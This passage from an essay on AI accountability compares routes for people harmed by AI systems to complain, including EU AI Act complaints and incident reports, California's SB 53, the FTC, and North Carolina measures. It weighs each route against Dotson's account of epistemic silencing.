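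These studies concern images and stories, where a mistake usually does less damage than a false arrest, but their method could still help with the gate. An employee who had been through it might suggest measuring the share of people whom the gate refuses every time. In the example of 1,000 people and 200 refusals, that share would be 0% if the refusals were spread evenly and 2% if they all fell on the same twenty people, while overall accuracy would be 98% in both cases. Her testimony would have led to a better measure, though the card would still need her own words to explain what the guards did.

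### Complaints to public authorities

Under Article 85 of the *EU AI Act*, any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces product rules, if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be a customer or a user. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures, but the article doesn't require the authority to give the complainant a decision or even a reply.

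The right to complain survived the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the right from the consolidated text of that date. The amendment did not delay this part of the Act, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But most of the rules a complainant would want to invoke do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A job applicant who suspects a hiring tool is biased can therefore complain now, but until December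 2027 she may struggle to name a rule the company has broken.

The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Systematic discrimination could therefore count. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a system's provider has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. For high-risk systems, this duty can have little effect until the delayed rules apply, but a separate duty already covers the most powerful general-purpose models.

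In these reports, the company describes what happened to the person harmed. It uses the European Commission's template to state what went wrong and the likely cause. Sidhu and colleagues note that the template's questions about who was affected focus narrowly on users. Neither the woman at the gate nor a rejected applicant is a user in that sense. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the provider must investigate an incident but has no specific duty to report what it found. It also shows that business customers have a more direct route than the public. A company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the EU's AI Office about the model's developer, while citizens complain to the national authorities.

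California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, instructs the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. But the reports must concern a "critical safety incident", which the law defines so narrowly that hardly any complaint in this subject would qualify. The incident must involve one of the following:

- a death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's core data without permission
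- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a death or injury that results from loss of control of a model
- a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

The law's narrow definition of an incident would exclude Kathryn's risk score, Thompson's treatment by the police and the woman's eleven late arrivals. The people most likely to know about a qualifying incident work for the developer. The law is better suited to warning of disasters than to handling complaints, and its narrow definition protects the office from receiving more reports than it could handle.

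Anyone in the United States can also report a company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The agency stores complaints in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, and uses them to look for patterns and choose cases, but it doesn't resolve individual complaints. A case can create rights that the original complainants lacked. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement banned the chain for five years from using the technology for security, and required it to investigate complaints about any other automated biometric security system and answer them in writing.

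*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) finds that North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework for AI recognises people who may be affected but specifies no way for them to complain. A proposed state law would make developers report safety incidents to the attorney general, but it also lacks a procedure for individuals. By contrast, a 2024 state law on AI-generated sexual images of minors and altered private images allows victims to sue, and a court can order the image destroyed. Legislators seem readier to give people a remedy when the harm is easy to define and the victim is easy to identify, but neither is easy when a gate fails for only a few people.

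### Which routes meet Dotson's conditions?

The table below compares the routes. The row for the reported-harms section describes the design in the invented entry, which nobody has yet tested.

| Route | Who may speak | Who decides what goes on the record | Does anyone owe the speaker an answer? | Must the model's documentation change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humble wording in a card | The developer | The developer | No | Only by the developer's choice |
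| Interactive card | Anyone who opens it | The user, for her own examples | No | No |
| Section for reported harms | Anyone harmed | The speaker and the developer, ideally with an outside editor | Yes, the developer | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, but mostly through the news | Editors | No | No |
| Flaw disclosure | Mainly researchers and skilled users | The developer or a shared reporting body | Depends on the programme | No |
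| Algorithmic Equity Toolkit | Residents and campaigners | Community groups and city officials | No, but officials face questions in public | No |
| Thick evaluation | Invited participants | Researchers, after discussion with participants | No | No |
| EU complaint | Anyone | A national authority | No | Only if the authority takes action |
| EU serious-incident report | The company | The company | No | No |
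| SB 53 report | Developers and the public | The state emergency office | No | No |
| FTC complaint | Anyone | The FTC | No, unless a later order requires it | Only through a later order |

Most of these routes only collect data. The data can reveal a fault that appears only occasionally in each of many workplaces, but an audience can collect many reports without understanding any of them.

To end quieting, somebody has to treat the speaker as a knower. In the invented entry, the developer does this by accepting her account of the guards despite having no measurement of their behaviour. An incident database only partly does this. Its editors take her seriously enough to record an allegation, but neither they nor the developer has to judge whether she knows what she is talking about.

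Smothering is harder to remedy, because the speaker needs some sign before she speaks that her audience can understand her. Published answers to earlier complaints would be better evidence of that than an empty form. Confidentiality reduces what she stands to lose if others misunderstand her, but doesn't help them understand her. Dotson also requires an audience to notice when it hasn't understood, and the thick evaluation workshops were good at showing participants what they hadn't understood. Participants from different parts of Pakistan were surprised to learn how differently they celebrated the festival of Nauroz, which one group marks with egg-breaking contests and another with music and sport. One said he would be a biased judge of images of Africa. A developer's engineers could learn the limits of their own judgement by attending such workshops instead of only receiving the results.

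Krafft and colleagues found that lawyers, technologists and people with experience of surveillance often confused one another at first, and reached a shared understanding only after several rounds of work. The researchers expect that reaching a full understanding with any one community would take many years. A complaint form can't build that understanding, but it can show which people the developer ought to meet.

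Documents that mention complaints vaguely may discourage them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a city's algorithm register, a public list of the automated systems it uses. The city's complaints procedure sent each complaint to the caseworker responsible, but an employee of a civil society organisation couldn't tell from the register how the city would handle a complaint, and so doubted whether making one was worthwhile. This doubt concerned efficiency rather than the city's ability to understand, so it isn't smothering in Dotson's sense, but it could keep people just as quiet.

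The same study found that, according to the city's documentation, nobody tracked error rates. Caseworkers might therefore settle complaints one at a time without anyone noticing a common cause, and nobody would ask the developer to fix it. The city could address both problems by stating in the register who reads complaints, how soon that person replies, how many complaints there have been about each system, and what changed as a result.
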